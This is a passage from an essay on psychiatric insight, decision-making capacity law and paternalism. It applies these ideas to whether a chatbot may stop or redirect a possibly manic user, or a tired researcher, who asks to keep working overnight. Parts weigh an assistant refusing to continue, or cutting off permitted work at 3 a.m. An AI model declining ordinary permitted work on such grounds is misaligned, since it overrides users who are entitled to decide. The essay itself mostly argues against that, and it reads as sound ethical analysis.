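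Patients with poor insight do score worse on card sorting, but not by much. Stratton, Yanos and Lysaker (2013), in *Insight, Neurocognition, and Schizophrenia*, cite a meta-analysis of 35 studies that found a correlation of 0.23 between insight and performance on this test, which means that only about 5 percent of the variation in insight (0.23 squared) goes along with test performance. Stratton and colleagues then followed 52 outpatients for six months and found that card sorting did not predict whose insight would change, but insight changed in only 18 of them, so this was a weak test of the theory. A broader rating of the patients' thinking had a correlation of 0.6 with insight at the start, but both ratings came from the same interview, so the clinician's general impression may have influenced both.

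Brain scans have not settled the matter. *The right occipital lobe and poor insight in first-episode psychosis* (2018) links poor insight to a region at the back of the brain that mainly handles vision, whereas the comparison with frontal damage would suggest a region at the front. In 1990 David thought it conceivable, "though highly speculative", that an undetected lesion in the right hemisphere might explain poor insight in schizophrenia.

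A second explanation is that people protect themselves from a painful fact. In the 1950s Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn asked the relatives of stroke patients what the patients had been like before. The patients who denied their paralysis had more often coped with earlier trouble by denying it, as *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* recounts. But the relatives had already seen the patients deny their paralysis, which may have influenced what they remembered. The defence theory also has difficulty explaining why anosognosia seems to be more common after damage to the right hemisphere, which controls the left arm, since a paralysed right arm is just as upsetting. Gainotti favours an explanation that combines deficit and defence, in which the damage affects a system that helps people tolerate unpleasant feelings, and they deny what they can't bear.

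The remaining possibility is that some patients understand the diagnosis and reasonably reject it. The journalist Rob Wipond, whom the psychiatrist Awais Aftab quotes in *Insight into “Insight”*, cites surveys in which patients most often refuse psychiatric drugs because the drugs help too little and the side effects are too severe. These reasons better explain why someone would refuse treatment than why they would not notice an illness. Aftab replies that patients in acute psychosis rarely dispute the idea of mental illness and only deny that it applies to them. Some of his delusional patients also denied having diabetes or HIV, despite clear test results.

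An older study that David cites gives both of them some support. Of 113 men with schizophrenia who were about to leave hospital, 46 percent would have called a person who heard voices mentally ill, but only 20 percent said that they had been mentally ill themselves, so some evidently accepted the idea but didn't apply it to themselves. Another 52 percent preferred words like "nerves" or "strain", which sounds more like disagreement about what to call their condition than a failure to recognize it.

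An assistant can't tell which explanation fits the manic user, but the difference matters. If the cause is a deficit, good arguments may have no effect. If it is a defence, they may hurt the user, and if it is a disagreement, the user may be partly right.

### Partial insight, and insight that comes and goes

In mania, insight can fade within days. A person who has been manic before may recognize the first short nights and racing thoughts as signs of another episode. As their mood rises, the same changes start to feel like energy, confidence and a quick mind, and the episode has also altered the judgment they use to assess them. Insight often returns as their mood settles.

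Recognizing a relapse early seems to help. David describes a study of 38 outpatients with schizophrenia, 24 of whom recognized that a relapse was beginning. Of those 24, 22 stabilized without going into hospital, while 7 of the 14 who didn't recognize it needed admission. As a group, the 14 had no more symptoms than the others, so severity of illness alone doesn't explain the difference. If mania is similar, the manic user was probably more likely to listen on Monday than on Friday.

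The usual scales are too slow to follow such changes. *The relative contributions of insight and neurocognition to intrinsic motivation in schizophrenia* used the SUMD to measure "current" insight over about a month. Hazan and colleagues found that researchers had rarely tested whether insight scales detect change at all.

Insight can also be partial at a single moment. Psychiatrists use the term "double awareness" for a state in which someone swings quickly between belief and doubt, or firmly believes something but is willing to test it. David mentions a man who felt that he had a power station inside him, with workers and cooling towers. He was sure it was there even though he knew this was impossible. Brooks's 50 requests for a reality check may have been a milder example, if he was ill at all.

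People can also sound as if they have insight when they don't. A 23-year-old woman with bipolar disorder sometimes told her doctors that her ego boundaries fused with her mother's, and at other times that she had been born with a chemical imbalance. She had picked up both explanations from previous treatment, and David calls this "pseudo-insight". Likewise, a user who jokes "I know I sound manic" and then returns to their theory knows how they sound but may not believe they are manic.

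### Does "no insight" only mean disagreeing with the psychiatrist?

Critics object that the concept of insight is circular. In a passage that Aftab quotes, the writer Rachel Aviv says that patients count as insightful to the extent that they agree with their doctor about what is wrong. The SUMD lends this objection some support. It assumes the patient has the disorder, so a patient who says "I'm not ill" gets the worst score, and a doctor may then read that score as another sign of illness. The objection matters because psychiatrists, and sometimes courts, cite poor insight to justify treating someone by force.

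David recognized a smaller circularity in his own scheme. If accepting treatment counts as insight, the finding that people with insight accept treatment is largely true by definition.

Aftab replies that we can describe insight without mentioning a diagnosis. A person has it if they notice that something unusual has happened to them, that it has affected their work and relationships, and that their view of the world no longer matches everyone else's. By this test, a user who sees all that but rejects the word "bipolar", or rejects psychiatry altogether, still has insight. The manic user, who sees none of it, lacks insight even if no doctor has ever examined them. Aftab recalls a court hearing in which a judge asked a patient about his involvement with the CIA, and his answer showed everyone in the room that he was deluded and didn't know it.

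This is a good answer for cases as clear as that one, but a weaker one when the community judging the person may be wrong or comes from a different culture. None of the scales that Hazan and colleagues reviewed had gone through formal cross-cultural adaptation. The answer is also weaker for scientific claims, because anyone with a new result disagrees with everyone else for a while. The tired researcher knows that colleagues will doubt the result and can say what would change their own mind, which is better evidence of insight than agreeing with the majority would be.

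An assistant that treated "I'm fine, keep going" as a warning sign would make the reasoning even more circular. If admitting to a problem suggests illness and denying one suggests illness without insight, neither answer can show that the tired researcher is well. The denial therefore shouldn't count as evidence by itself, and any grounds for concern have to come from the rest of the conversation.

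### The cost of seeing it

People with psychosis who have better insight often have more symptoms of depression. *Mapping Insight Dimensions and Symptom Dynamics in Schizophrenia* (2025) cites research that found this both during and after psychosis, and attributes some of the distress to stigma, including patients' stigma toward themselves. A review by Vilaplana and colleagues (2015) includes a study of 107 people with first-episode psychosis, in which those who had attempted suicide were more likely to recognize that they were mentally ill. The researchers ran many comparisons, so this result could be due to chance. Other studies link poor insight to a higher risk of suicide in some patients.

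The link with depression isn't firm either. Michel and colleagues had depression scores for most of their 531 patients and found almost no correlation with awareness of the illness. Where a link does exist, recognizing that one is ill may cause depression, or depression may make people readier to believe the worst about themselves. After mania, a falling mood could bring on both depression and awareness of the illness.

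Making patients with brain damage aware of their condition can distress them. Gainotti reports that people who regain awareness after a severe brain injury may become anxious or depressed. In one case, therapists showed a man videos of himself, which made him realise that he was paralysed. He was so distressed that he later tried to avoid further sessions.

An assistant that presses the manic user to accept that they are ill could succeed in the same way, at four in the morning, when the user is alone and has no appointment the next day. This is a reason not to press the label on them, but it doesn't justify going along with their theory. The user can also accept help without accepting the label. David quotes researchers whose patients consistently said "no" when asked if they were ill or needed treatment, but were quite willing to take their medication in hospital. The manic user could likewise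 go to bed without agreeing that they are manic.

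## Does lacking insight mean lacking the capacity to decide?

People who don't know they are ill still make many good decisions. Before overruling a patient, doctors and courts therefore ask whether the patient can make that particular decision. If the manic user can decide whether to continue the chat, their lack of insight is a much weaker reason for the assistant to stop.

### Four abilities

In 1995 the American researchers Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out four abilities that a person needs in order to consent to treatment. Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, take them as their starting point, and so does most research on the subject. Suppose a doctor offers lithium, a drug that steadies mood, to someone with bipolar disorder:

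- **Understanding** means taking in the relevant information. The patient can explain in their own words that lithium makes further episodes less likely and requires regular blood tests.
- **Appreciation** means seeing that the information applies to oneself. A patient who explains lithium perfectly, but believes that their body no longer obeys the laws of chemistry, lacks it.
- **Reasoning** means using the information to compare the options, for instance by weighing the risk of another episode against shaky hands.
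- **Expressing a choice** means stating a decision and holding to it long enough for someone to act on it.

Appreciation is the closest of the four abilities to insight, but it covers only the facts that matter to the decision. Someone who is wrong about their diagnosis can still appreciate the facts they need to decide about treatment for a broken wrist.

### The test in English law

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, has a similar list. A person is unable to make a decision if they fail at any one of four things: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating their decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing, and the person needs to remember it only for as long as the decision takes.

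The second condition is that the inability must result from an impairment or disturbance in how the person's mind or brain works. Someone who can't think clearly because a relative is bullying them may need help, but they do not lack capacity under the Act.

The opening principles of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* make it hard to take a decision away from anyone. The Act presumes that everyone has capacity unless somebody shows that they more likely than not lack it. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them decide. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity.

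The last principle clearly protects the tired researcher. It also protects the manic user up to a point, because wanting to stay up all night with a chatbot doesn't by itself show that they are unable to make that decision. An assessor has to look at how they reached it.

### How the MacArthur interview works

Researchers usually assess the four abilities with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), an interview that Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague published in 1997. The interviewer learns about the patient's condition and proposed treatment from the notes and the clinical team. To test understanding, they then explain the condition, the treatment, and its benefits and risks, and ask the patient to repeat each part in their own words.

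To test appreciation, the interviewer tells the patient what the doctors think is wrong and asks if they have any reason to doubt it. The interviewer also asks whether the treatment might do them some good. Patients lose points if they disagree because of a delusion or without a comprehensible reason. They also lose points for blaming psychotic symptoms on something like stress at work. Finally, to test reasoning, the interviewer asks the patient to choose an option and explain why it seems better than the alternative.

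Understanding is scored out of 6, appreciation out of 4 and reasoning out of 8, with no total score or pass mark. The clinician uses these scores and an ordinary clinical interview to decide whether the patient has capacity. Clinicians who do this usually agree with each other. *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients* (Owen, David and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier studies in which agreement was above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

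### How well insight predicts capacity

Several of the same researchers had already used the interview with 112 newly admitted patients at the Maudsley, a psychiatric hospital in London. In results published in 2005, they judged that 49 of the patients (43.8 percent) could not decide about their own medication. The true proportion was probably higher, because patients who were psychotic or held against their will were less likely to take part.

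Patients without capacity were more likely to have a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder, to have delusions and to be in hospital involuntarily. Hearing voices made no significant difference, nor did age, sex or education. The largest gap was in insight, where the typical score on a scale from 0 to 28 was 22 for patients with capacity and 6.7 for those without. When the researchers analysed the clinical factors together, only insight still had a statistically significant link with capacity.

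Owen and colleagues then studied 200 patients at the same hospital, of whom 115 lacked capacity to decide about medication or admission. They tested how well an insight score alone would separate patients with capacity from those without it. They measured this by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with capacity has a higher insight score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing at random would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. They also looked for the cut-off score that best separated the two groups.

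| Diagnosis | Lacked capacity | Area under the curve | Best cut-off (out of 28) | Correct for patients with capacity | Correct for patients without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic disorders | 69 of 93 | 0.92 | 15 | 83% | 87% |
| Bipolar disorder | 23 of 29 | 0.99 | 24 | 83% | 95.5% |
| Non-psychotic disorders, mainly depression | 16 of 64 | 0.86 | 18 | 100% | 44% |

The near-perfect bipolar result of 0.99 mostly shows that insight scores can separate manic patients from depressed ones. Of the 23 patients admitted with mania, 22 lacked capacity, and five of the six bipolar patients who had capacity were depressed at the time. Since only one manic patient had capacity, we can learn little from this result about which manic patients can decide.

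In the non-psychotic group, more than half of the patients who lacked capacity scored above the cut-off on the insight scale. One woman with depression had insight according to the scale but could not decide about medication. She correctly attributed her terrible mood to a depressive illness, which earned her full points for that question, but she experienced the illness as guilt and punishment, so treating it made no sense to her.

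Owen and colleagues do not recommend using insight as a test of capacity. One reason for caution is that measures of the two overlap by design. The MacArthur capacity interview and insight scales both assess whether patients accept their diagnosis, so a patient who denies being ill will tend to do badly on both, at least when the decision is about treating that illness. But the overlap doesn't only reflect obedience, since recognizing one's symptoms as abnormal predicted capacity at least as well as accepting treatment did.

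All these patients were ill enough to need a hospital bed, so they tell us little about people who write to chatbots. Even in hospital, psychiatric patients lacked capacity only somewhat more often than general medical patients. Calcedo-Barba and colleagues report a pooled analysis in which the rates were 45 percent and 34 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Outpatients did better. In *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, Vincens Pons, Salvador‐Carulla and colleagues (2020) found that more than 70 percent of outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder understood their treatment options. Among inpatients, capacity tended to improve between admission and discharge.

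Rates of incapacity differed between ethnic groups in both Maudsley studies. In the earlier one, patients from Black and minority ethnic groups had 2.36 times the odds of lacking capacity. Once the researchers allowed for diagnosis and country of birth, the figure fell to 1.11, or almost no difference. African-Caribbean patients still had higher odds when diagnosis was taken into account, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. In the later study, 34 of 40 Black African patients lacked capacity, compared with 45 of 106 White European patients. Differences in diagnosis, self-harm and substance misuse explained much of this gap, and chance could account for the rest.

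Owen and colleagues leave open whether part of the remaining gap came from the interview itself, through differences of language or culture. The same concern applies to an assistant, which would be judging people by how they write and could easily mistake a user's religious language or unfamiliar idiom for a failure to face facts.

### What courts mean by insight

The 2005 team suggested that insight might be a more reliable basis for forced treatment than capacity, because clinicians find insight the more natural concept. The barrister Neil Allen objected in *Is Capacity “In Sight”?*, warning that a clinical idea with at least seven definitions could replace the legal test.

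Something like this does happen in the Court of Protection, which hears disputes about capacity in England and Wales. Gurbai, Fitton and Martin (2020), in *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, searched all 412 of its judgments published between 2007 and 2018 on a legal database. A patient's insight played a role in 53 of them. None of the 53 defined the term, and none mentioned a test or scale for measuring it. Gurbai and colleagues had to work out its meaning from how judges and expert witnesses used it, and they found five main uses. A person who "lacked insight" might:

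- not accept that they had a mental health problem
- not understand the problem
- not recognize a risk
- not recognize that they needed care or support
- not see the value of treatment

The judgments often left unclear how a lack of insight was supposed to affect capacity. Some mentioned both, one after the other. Others treated the lack of insight as direct proof that a person couldn't make a certain kind of decision, and one used the phrase "decision-making capacity/insight" as if the two were the same thing. The better judgments explained the connection, for example that a woman could not weigh the danger of going out alone because she didn't realize how unsafe she was near traffic.

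Published judgments are a small and possibly unusual selection of cases, so the survey can't show how often this happens in ordinary hearings. But the five meanings would lead to quite different conclusions about the manic user. If "no insight" means that they reject the word "manic", it has little bearing on whether they can decide about tonight's chat, but it matters a lot if it means that they can't see the risk of another night without sleep.

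### JB and the amputation

JB was 62 and had lived with paranoid schizophrenia since her twenties, but she did not believe she was mentally ill. In 2013 her right foot became gangrenous, and by the end of January 2014 it had come off, leaving an open wound. Surgeons advised amputating part of the leg to close the wound and prevent infection. JB sometimes agreed and sometimes refused. The hospital trust asked the court to declare that she lacked capacity and to approve the operation, with sedation if she resisted.

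The professionals disagreed about whether she had the capacity to decide. One psychologist assessed her in the morning and again in the afternoon, and reached opposite conclusions. Her community psychiatrist thought she couldn't weigh the information because she played down and disbelieved what the doctors told her. An independent psychiatrist found that she understood the main risks, including death, and was consistent in her reasons. She told him she had "a horror of the whole thing" and wanted to keep as much of the leg as possible. A surgeon who discussed her medical history with her said few patients would give a better account of it.

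In *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014), Mr Justice Peter Jackson ruled that JB, who had schizophrenia, could decide for herself about surgery. He found "no necessary correlation" between lacking insight into the illness and being unable to make that decision. She needed only the broad, general understanding expected of anyone else. He considered it ordinary for someone facing a terrible choice to cope, as she had, by avoiding the subject, changing her mind and playing down the danger. He warned against demanding more of people whose capacity is in doubt than of everyone else.

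The judge in JB's case did not dispute the trust's point that she lacked capacity to decide about treatment for schizophrenia itself. Allen describes an older case that did concern treatment for the mental illness itself. Mr B, a patient in a high-security hospital, refused antipsychotic drugs. Most of his doctors thought he had bipolar disorder. The judge in his case accepted that he could understand and remember what the doctors told him, but concluded that he couldn't weigh the reasons for taking the drugs because he would not even consider that he might be ill.

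Allen doubts that people need to believe information to weigh it, since an atheist can surely consent to a religious wedding. Courts have since moved some way toward this view. *Capacity, insight and professional cultures*, on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reports that the Court of Appeal held in 2024 that apparent disbelief can't be used as a shortcut to finding that someone lacks capacity. In 2025, in the case of a man known as CT, the Court of Protection held the same about lack of insight.

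The first judge in CT's case held that, to have capacity, CT had to understand his own diagnoses, among other things. The appeal succeeded because this requirement is circular and risks making a finding of incapacity inevitable for anyone who lacks insight, according to *Case (Insight and capacity). CT v London Borough of Lambeth*, a summary on a mental health law forum.

NICE, which advises health and care services in England, now also tells assessors that capacity and insight are "2 distinct concepts" and that a person may have capacity without insight. An assessor who thinks insight is relevant must record what they mean by it and how it affects the person's capacity. If they conclude that the person can't decide, they must also explain why the decision shows incapacity and isn't merely unwise. Gurbai and colleagues found no judgment that fully met the requirements on insight, although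 nearly all the judgments predated the guidance.

### Can the two users decide to keep going?

In the opening example, the decision is whether to spend tonight working on the theory with the assistant. An assessor would begin by listing what the user needs to know. After CT's case, "you are manic" should not be on the list, because the manic user would then fail before anyone had asked a question. A fair list for both users might look like this:

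- A few more hours of work will mean another short night.
- A week of short nights makes mistakes more likely and can set off serious illness in some people.
- The assistant can be wrong, and may praise an idea that doesn't work.
- The work can continue tomorrow.

Users don't have to raise these points themselves. The checklist in Mental Health Law Online's *CT v London Borough of Lambeth* requires the assessor to share the relevant information and help the person understand it. For an assistant, this means telling the user plainly what harm another night might do before concluding anything from their failure to mention it.

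| Ability | Tired researcher | Manic user | What a chat can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can explain what another short night might do | Can probably explain it too | A good deal, if the user puts it in their own words |
| Appreciation | Accepts that it applies to them | May believe they no longer need sleep | Something, if the user talks about their own state |
| Reasoning | Compares a tired mistake with a missed deadline | May argue fluently from the belief that the world can't wait | Whether the argument holds together, but often not whether its premises are true |
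| Expressing a choice | "Please don't tell me to rest, just keep going" | "Don't tell me to rest, keep going" | What they want now, but not whether it will last |

Both users express a choice equally well, and both can probably explain the effects of lost sleep, although an assistant would have to ask them to, since "yes, I know" shows very little. They are most likely to differ in appreciation. If asked what another short night might do to them, the researcher could write, "I'll be useless tomorrow and I'll have to recheck the second half, but the deadline is at noon." The manic user, who understands the risk but doesn't see that it applies to them, could write, "That's true for ordinary brains, but mine has stopped needing sleep."

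Reasoning is a poor substitute for appreciation when judging capacity, even though a long chat contains so much of it. In a later study by the Maudsley group, 48 psychiatric patients understood the information well but still lacked capacity. Of these, 45 had poor appreciation and only 8 had poor reasoning. Medical patients showed the opposite pattern, and all 12 who understood well but lacked capacity reasoned poorly. An assistant that checks only for muddled thinking might therefore notice a feverish user and miss a manic one. The manic user's arguments are also mostly about physics, so twenty pages of algebra don't show how the user decided to stay up, whether or not the algebra is right.

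A manic user may still have the capacity to decide to keep a conversation going, even though the Maudsley results might suggest otherwise. Those patients were deciding about medication and hospital admission in the worst days of an episode, and choosing how to spend an evening is a much less demanding decision. A manic user who says, "I know I'll feel worse later, and I'd still rather work," appreciates the main consequence and can probably make this decision, even if they reject the idea that they are ill. A user who sincerely believes they can never be tired again probably can't make it. Someone who has written only "Don't tell me to rest" could be in either position.

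Asking more questions would help, but a chat still wouldn't be a proper assessment. Karim and Hurst report in *Presumption of capacity* that in a 2025 case the Court of Protection gave limited weight to expert evidence based solely on paper assessments. An assistant can ask the user questions, which a person reading a file can't do, but it has only what the user types. Karim and Hurst also note that refusing an assessment or behaving badly does not prove incapacity. If the manic user snaps, "Stop quizzing me," the assistant has learned only that they are annoyed, and the tired researcher might be annoyed too.

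NICE tells assessors to explain that they are assessing someone's capacity, and why, and warns that people can find this distressing. An assistant that slipped test questions into a chat about physics would be hiding the assessment from the user, and one that announced it would probably cause distress. Asking an ordinary question because the answer matters to tonight's work, such as whether the user is alert enough to catch an error, seems more honest than either. It would not give a formal finding about capacity, but an assistant has no authority to make one.

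NICE advises assessors to choose the best time for a decision, waiting if they can until the person is less anxious or distressed. A psychiatrist who comes back in the morning is supporting the patient's ability to choose, but an assistant that puts off the theory until morning has already overridden the user, who was deciding what to do tonight.

### The disability-rights objection

Some disability-rights advocates think nobody should use capacity tests to take decisions away from people. They rely on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, which recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means the right to hold rights and to have one's decisions count in law. The advocates argue that people should keep this right even when they have lost some of the mental ability to decide.

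The UN committee that monitors the convention took this position in 2014. It argued that tests of decision-making ability discriminate because people apply them only to those with disabilities, and that the tests assume an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind. In the committee's view, states should replace decisions made on someone's behalf with support that the person is free to refuse. If others still can't find out what the person wants, they should act on the best interpretation of the person's "will and preferences", not on what they think would be good for the person.

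The two users give the first argument some support. Suppose the tired researcher is too proud to admit that exhaustion affects them, and reasons as badly about sleep as the manic user does. Under the English test, the manic user could lose the right to decide because of this mistake, but the researcher would keep it because pride isn't an impairment of the mind or brain. The unexplained part of the ethnic differences at the Maudsley, and the psychologist who changed their mind about JB over lunch, give some support to the second argument.

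Defenders of capacity tests reply that the alternatives can be worse for disabled people. English mental health law lets doctors detain and treat people who have the capacity to refuse. In the 2005 Maudsley study, the hospital was holding six patients who had capacity. A law based on capacity would have upheld their refusals. JB kept the right to decide about her leg because the court applied the test properly. The Mental Capacity Act already forbids finding that someone lacks capacity because of a diagnosis alone, and it requires that people get help with a decision before anyone concludes they can't make it.

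Defenders also doubt that "will and preferences" can settle the hardest cases, because the two can conflict. A person's lasting will might be to stay well and keep their job, while their preference at four in the morning is to work on the theory until dawn. Deciding which to follow means judging whether the present wish is really the person's own, which is close to what a capacity test is meant to assess.

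The reply shows that doctors and courts need some such test for serious decisions. It does not remove the risk of discrimination, and an assistant has fewer safeguards than a court does. JB had a lawyer, an independent psychiatrist and a public hearing. A user whom an assistant wrongly judges incapable has none of these, and may never learn that it made the judgement. An assistant can avoid some of the unfairness by responding to what a user says about tonight rather than to a diagnosis they once mentioned. It could tell both the researcher and the manic user about the possible effects of another short night, and tell both when a proof is wrong, without first deciding which of them is ill.

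## When may someone be overruled for their own good?

Suppose the assistant has warned the manic user about what another short night might do, and the user, who doesn't think the warning applies to them, writes "keep going" again. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone may do more than warn such a person, and much of the argument goes back to an example about a bridge.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

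In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may advise or persuade adults for their own good, but may use force against them only to prevent harm to others. He imagined someone about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, anyone may seize the person and turn them back. Mill thought this doesn't really infringe their liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the person "does not desire to fall into the river".

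If the bridge only might collapse, others should give a warning and then stand aside, because only the person crossing can judge whether the risk is worth taking. Mill made an exception for children, for people who are delirious, and for anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

The manic user seems to fit this exception. But the tired researcher has spent a week thinking about little except one result, and Mill gave no test for telling healthy absorption from the disabling kind.

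Mill's remarks on the sale of poisons suggest how far a warning may go. He would let the law require a label on poisons, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make poisons expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. A one-sentence warning about lost sleep is like the label, while making the researcher prove they are well before each new page would be like the certificate. Neither helps much with the manic user, who has read the warning but thinks it doesn't apply to them.

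### Soft paternalism

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), turned the bridge example into a general rule. The state may stop people from harming themselves only if their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or if it needs to interrupt them briefly to find out whether it is. This rule is called soft paternalism, a name Feinberg disliked because he thought the purpose was to carry out the person's real choice, not to overrule it. A choice that comes from ignorance, coercion, drugs or derangement might be "as alien to him as the choices of someone else".

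Feinberg was writing about law, but one of his cases resembles a chat because it involves a second person who is asked to take part. In this case, someone who is drunk and badly informed agrees to a dangerous proposal. Others may block it until the next day, but if the person agrees again when sober and fully informed, the others must let it go ahead.

A night's sleep would settle the tired researcher's case in the same way. But the manic user might wake after three hours just as certain as before, and the episode could last for weeks. Interrupting them until they are well would no longer be brief, so Feinberg's second ground for interfering, to find out whether the choice is voluntary, can't justify it.

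Feinberg would require a choice to be more voluntary as the possible harm becomes more serious or more likely. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on their toast in the belief that it is strawberry, a friend might mention it but shouldn't grab the knife. If they are about to put arsenic on their eggs, the friend should step in and find out whether they know what it is. Feinberg would also require more voluntariness when the harm can't be undone, since nobody can later correct a mistake about whether the choice was voluntary.

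Under these rules, the assistant should worry less about another page of theory than about what the user does with it. The user can throw away a page, but sending a resignation letter or transferring savings may be impossible to reverse, so the assistant has a much better reason to stop and check if the manic user asks for help with either.

Feinberg would not require a choice to be more voluntary just because its goal seems foolish, as this would replace the person's values with other people's. But if someone doesn't know of a safer way to reach the same goal, their choice is less voluntary than it looks. The assistant could therefore point out to both users that the work can continue tomorrow. If they understand this and still prefer to continue tonight, their preference counts.

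In several of Feinberg's other cases, the verdict depends on whether the person is wrong about the facts:

| Person | What they believe | Feinberg's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A walker who reads the sign at an unsafe bridge | The warning is a lie, perhaps a capitalist plot | Stop them |
| An inventor on a rooftop wearing cloth-wrapped iron wings | The wings will work | Stop them |
| Dr Brink, a brilliant scientist who has spent ten years on plastic wings | The wings will work, though most experts doubt it and nobody knows | Let him try |
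| Mr Roe, who knows that the drug he wants will probably harm him | The pleasure is worth the harm | Let him choose |

The philosopher Richard Arneson disagreed about the walker. He thought people are responsible for their mistakes if they had a fair chance to avoid them, so a clearly visible sign would be enough. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, he called an earlier version of Feinberg's rule a "very severe hedging" of Mill's ban on paternalism. Feinberg answered that the suspicious walker may be unreasonable but still hasn't chosen to fall.

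The manic user who says that ordinary brains need sleep but theirs doesn't is in much the same position as this walker. But even Arneson's test may not count against them, because if the illness stops them from seeing that a warning applies to them, they haven't had a fair chance to avoid the mistake.

But Feinberg would stop the walker only because others know that the bridge is unsafe. Where there is only expert opinion, as with Dr Brink, Feinberg would sometimes let people act on their own view. An assistant may be almost certain that the manic user's proof is wrong without knowing that another hour of conversation will harm them. Present evidence makes the harm likely but doesn't prove it, so Feinberg's rule gives only limited support for ending the chat.

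He did allow others to step in first and ask questions afterwards in one case, when the act is something hardly anyone would do voluntarily, such as chopping off their own hand. This exception doesn't cover working through the night on an idea that seems important, because plenty of healthy people choose to do that.

### Hard paternalism, and a blurred line

A hard paternalist would sometimes stop the tired researcher too, even though the researcher understands and accepts the risk. The philosopher Sarah Conly defends this position in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that predictable errors in reasoning often lead people to choose badly by the standard of their own long-term goals. In her view, the state may therefore forbid some choices, such as smoking, if a ban works and does more good than harm. Since the researcher wants a correct paper and exhausted people make mistakes, someone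 could use Conly's argument to defend an assistant that stops work at 3 a.m.

Such a rule would probably fail her own test. The assistant doesn't know how much missing the deadline would hurt the researcher, and the researcher can open another chatbot, so the rule would annoy many people and persuade few of them to go to bed. Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism, says two of the strongest objections to it in general are that it has no clear stopping point and that people develop by making choices. In an earlier essay, *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg warned that treating adults as children will in time make them like children.

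The distinction between hard and soft paternalism is less clear than Feinberg hoped. Govert den Hartogh, in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2015), points out that Mill's walker will be grateful once someone explains about the bridge. A woman with dementia whose family won't let her cook will not be grateful, even after an explanation. Her family may be able to justify the decision to others but not to her. The manic user is much more like this woman than like the walker, so telling them that the assistant is only protecting their real choice would probably sound false and patronizing.

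Den Hartogh also notes that complying with someone's wishes can be paternalistic. If a family lets the woman cook only because refusing would upset her, they aren't treating the decision as hers. Likewise, an assistant that keeps adding to the theory just to keep the manic user calm is humouring them rather than respecting their autonomy.

### Should riskier choices require more capacity?

Feinberg's rule has a counterpart in medical ethics, often called the sliding scale. Buchanan and Brock (1986) argue in *Deciding for Others* that the riskier a decision is, the more capacity a patient should need to make it. Someone choosing between two similar antibiotics needs little, while someone refusing life-saving treatment needs a great deal. Defenders of the sliding scale want to balance the error of deferring to someone who lacks capacity (for the assistant, a miss) against the error of overruling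 someone who has it (a false alarm). They argue that a miss becomes worse as the possible harm grows, so the standard should rise too.

In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with psychiatrists who assess patients in general hospitals, several described setting a higher threshold for capacity when the risk was greater. In one case, an assessor first found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech therapist established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

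The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that the sliding scale could make someone competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Jonathan Pugh, in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* (2024), illustrates this with Joe, who needs a safe operation that could save his life. Accepting carries little risk but refusing could kill him, so Joe needs much more capacity to refuse than to accept, although he has to understand the same facts either way. In practice, a doctor could respect his decision only when it was the one the doctor wanted. Similarly, an assistant might treat the manic user as competent to agree to go to bed but not to stay up.

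Buchanan and Brock accept this result. Others defend it with the analogy of a mediocre tightrope walker, who may be competent to cross with a safety net but not without one. Pugh replies that a competent tightrope walker is by definition someone who doesn't fall off, but a person can be fully able to make a decision that hurts them. JB, who might have died without surgery on her leg, is an example.

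Den Hartogh keeps part of the sliding scale but applies it to the whole choice. If one option is dangerous, a person may need more capacity to choose between them, whichever they prefer. Someone who lacks that capacity doesn't have the authority to say either yes or no. This removes the oddity, but it also means that the manic user's agreement to go to bed wouldn't be a valid decision. Few people would object, because a person doesn't need special authority to do something harmless.

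He would ultimately prefer to drop the single pass mark and have people openly weigh the likely harm, how much the choice matters to the person, how badly overruling them would infringe their autonomy, and how well they can decide. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, also separate competence from the question of whether to overrule someone, arguing that incompetence is neither necessary nor sufficient for setting aside a refusal. Both positions are more honest than raising the standard for competence until the patient fails it, but they leave room for hard paternalism, which is overruling a person who can decide perfectly well.

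Pugh would keep the bar where it is and ask for better evidence when more is at stake. In one of his examples, an elderly man in hospital with a broken leg no longer wants to return to his care home, and the nurses think he may be depressed and confused. They could consult a specialist, who might find that he isn't depressed, and his daughter, who might reveal that his new wish contradicts everything he has said before. Better evidence can therefore reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the bar reduces one only by increasing the other.

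This is the most convincing reply to Wicclair, but it is difficult for an assistant to apply. The assistant can ask another question, but it has no specialist or daughter to consult, so its evidence stays limited even when the stakes are high. Pugh adds that a closer assessment can weaken people's trust in themselves, so asking more questions can also do harm. The assistant can reasonably ask more questions before helping with a resignation letter than before checking an equation.

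### Is declining to continue an interference?

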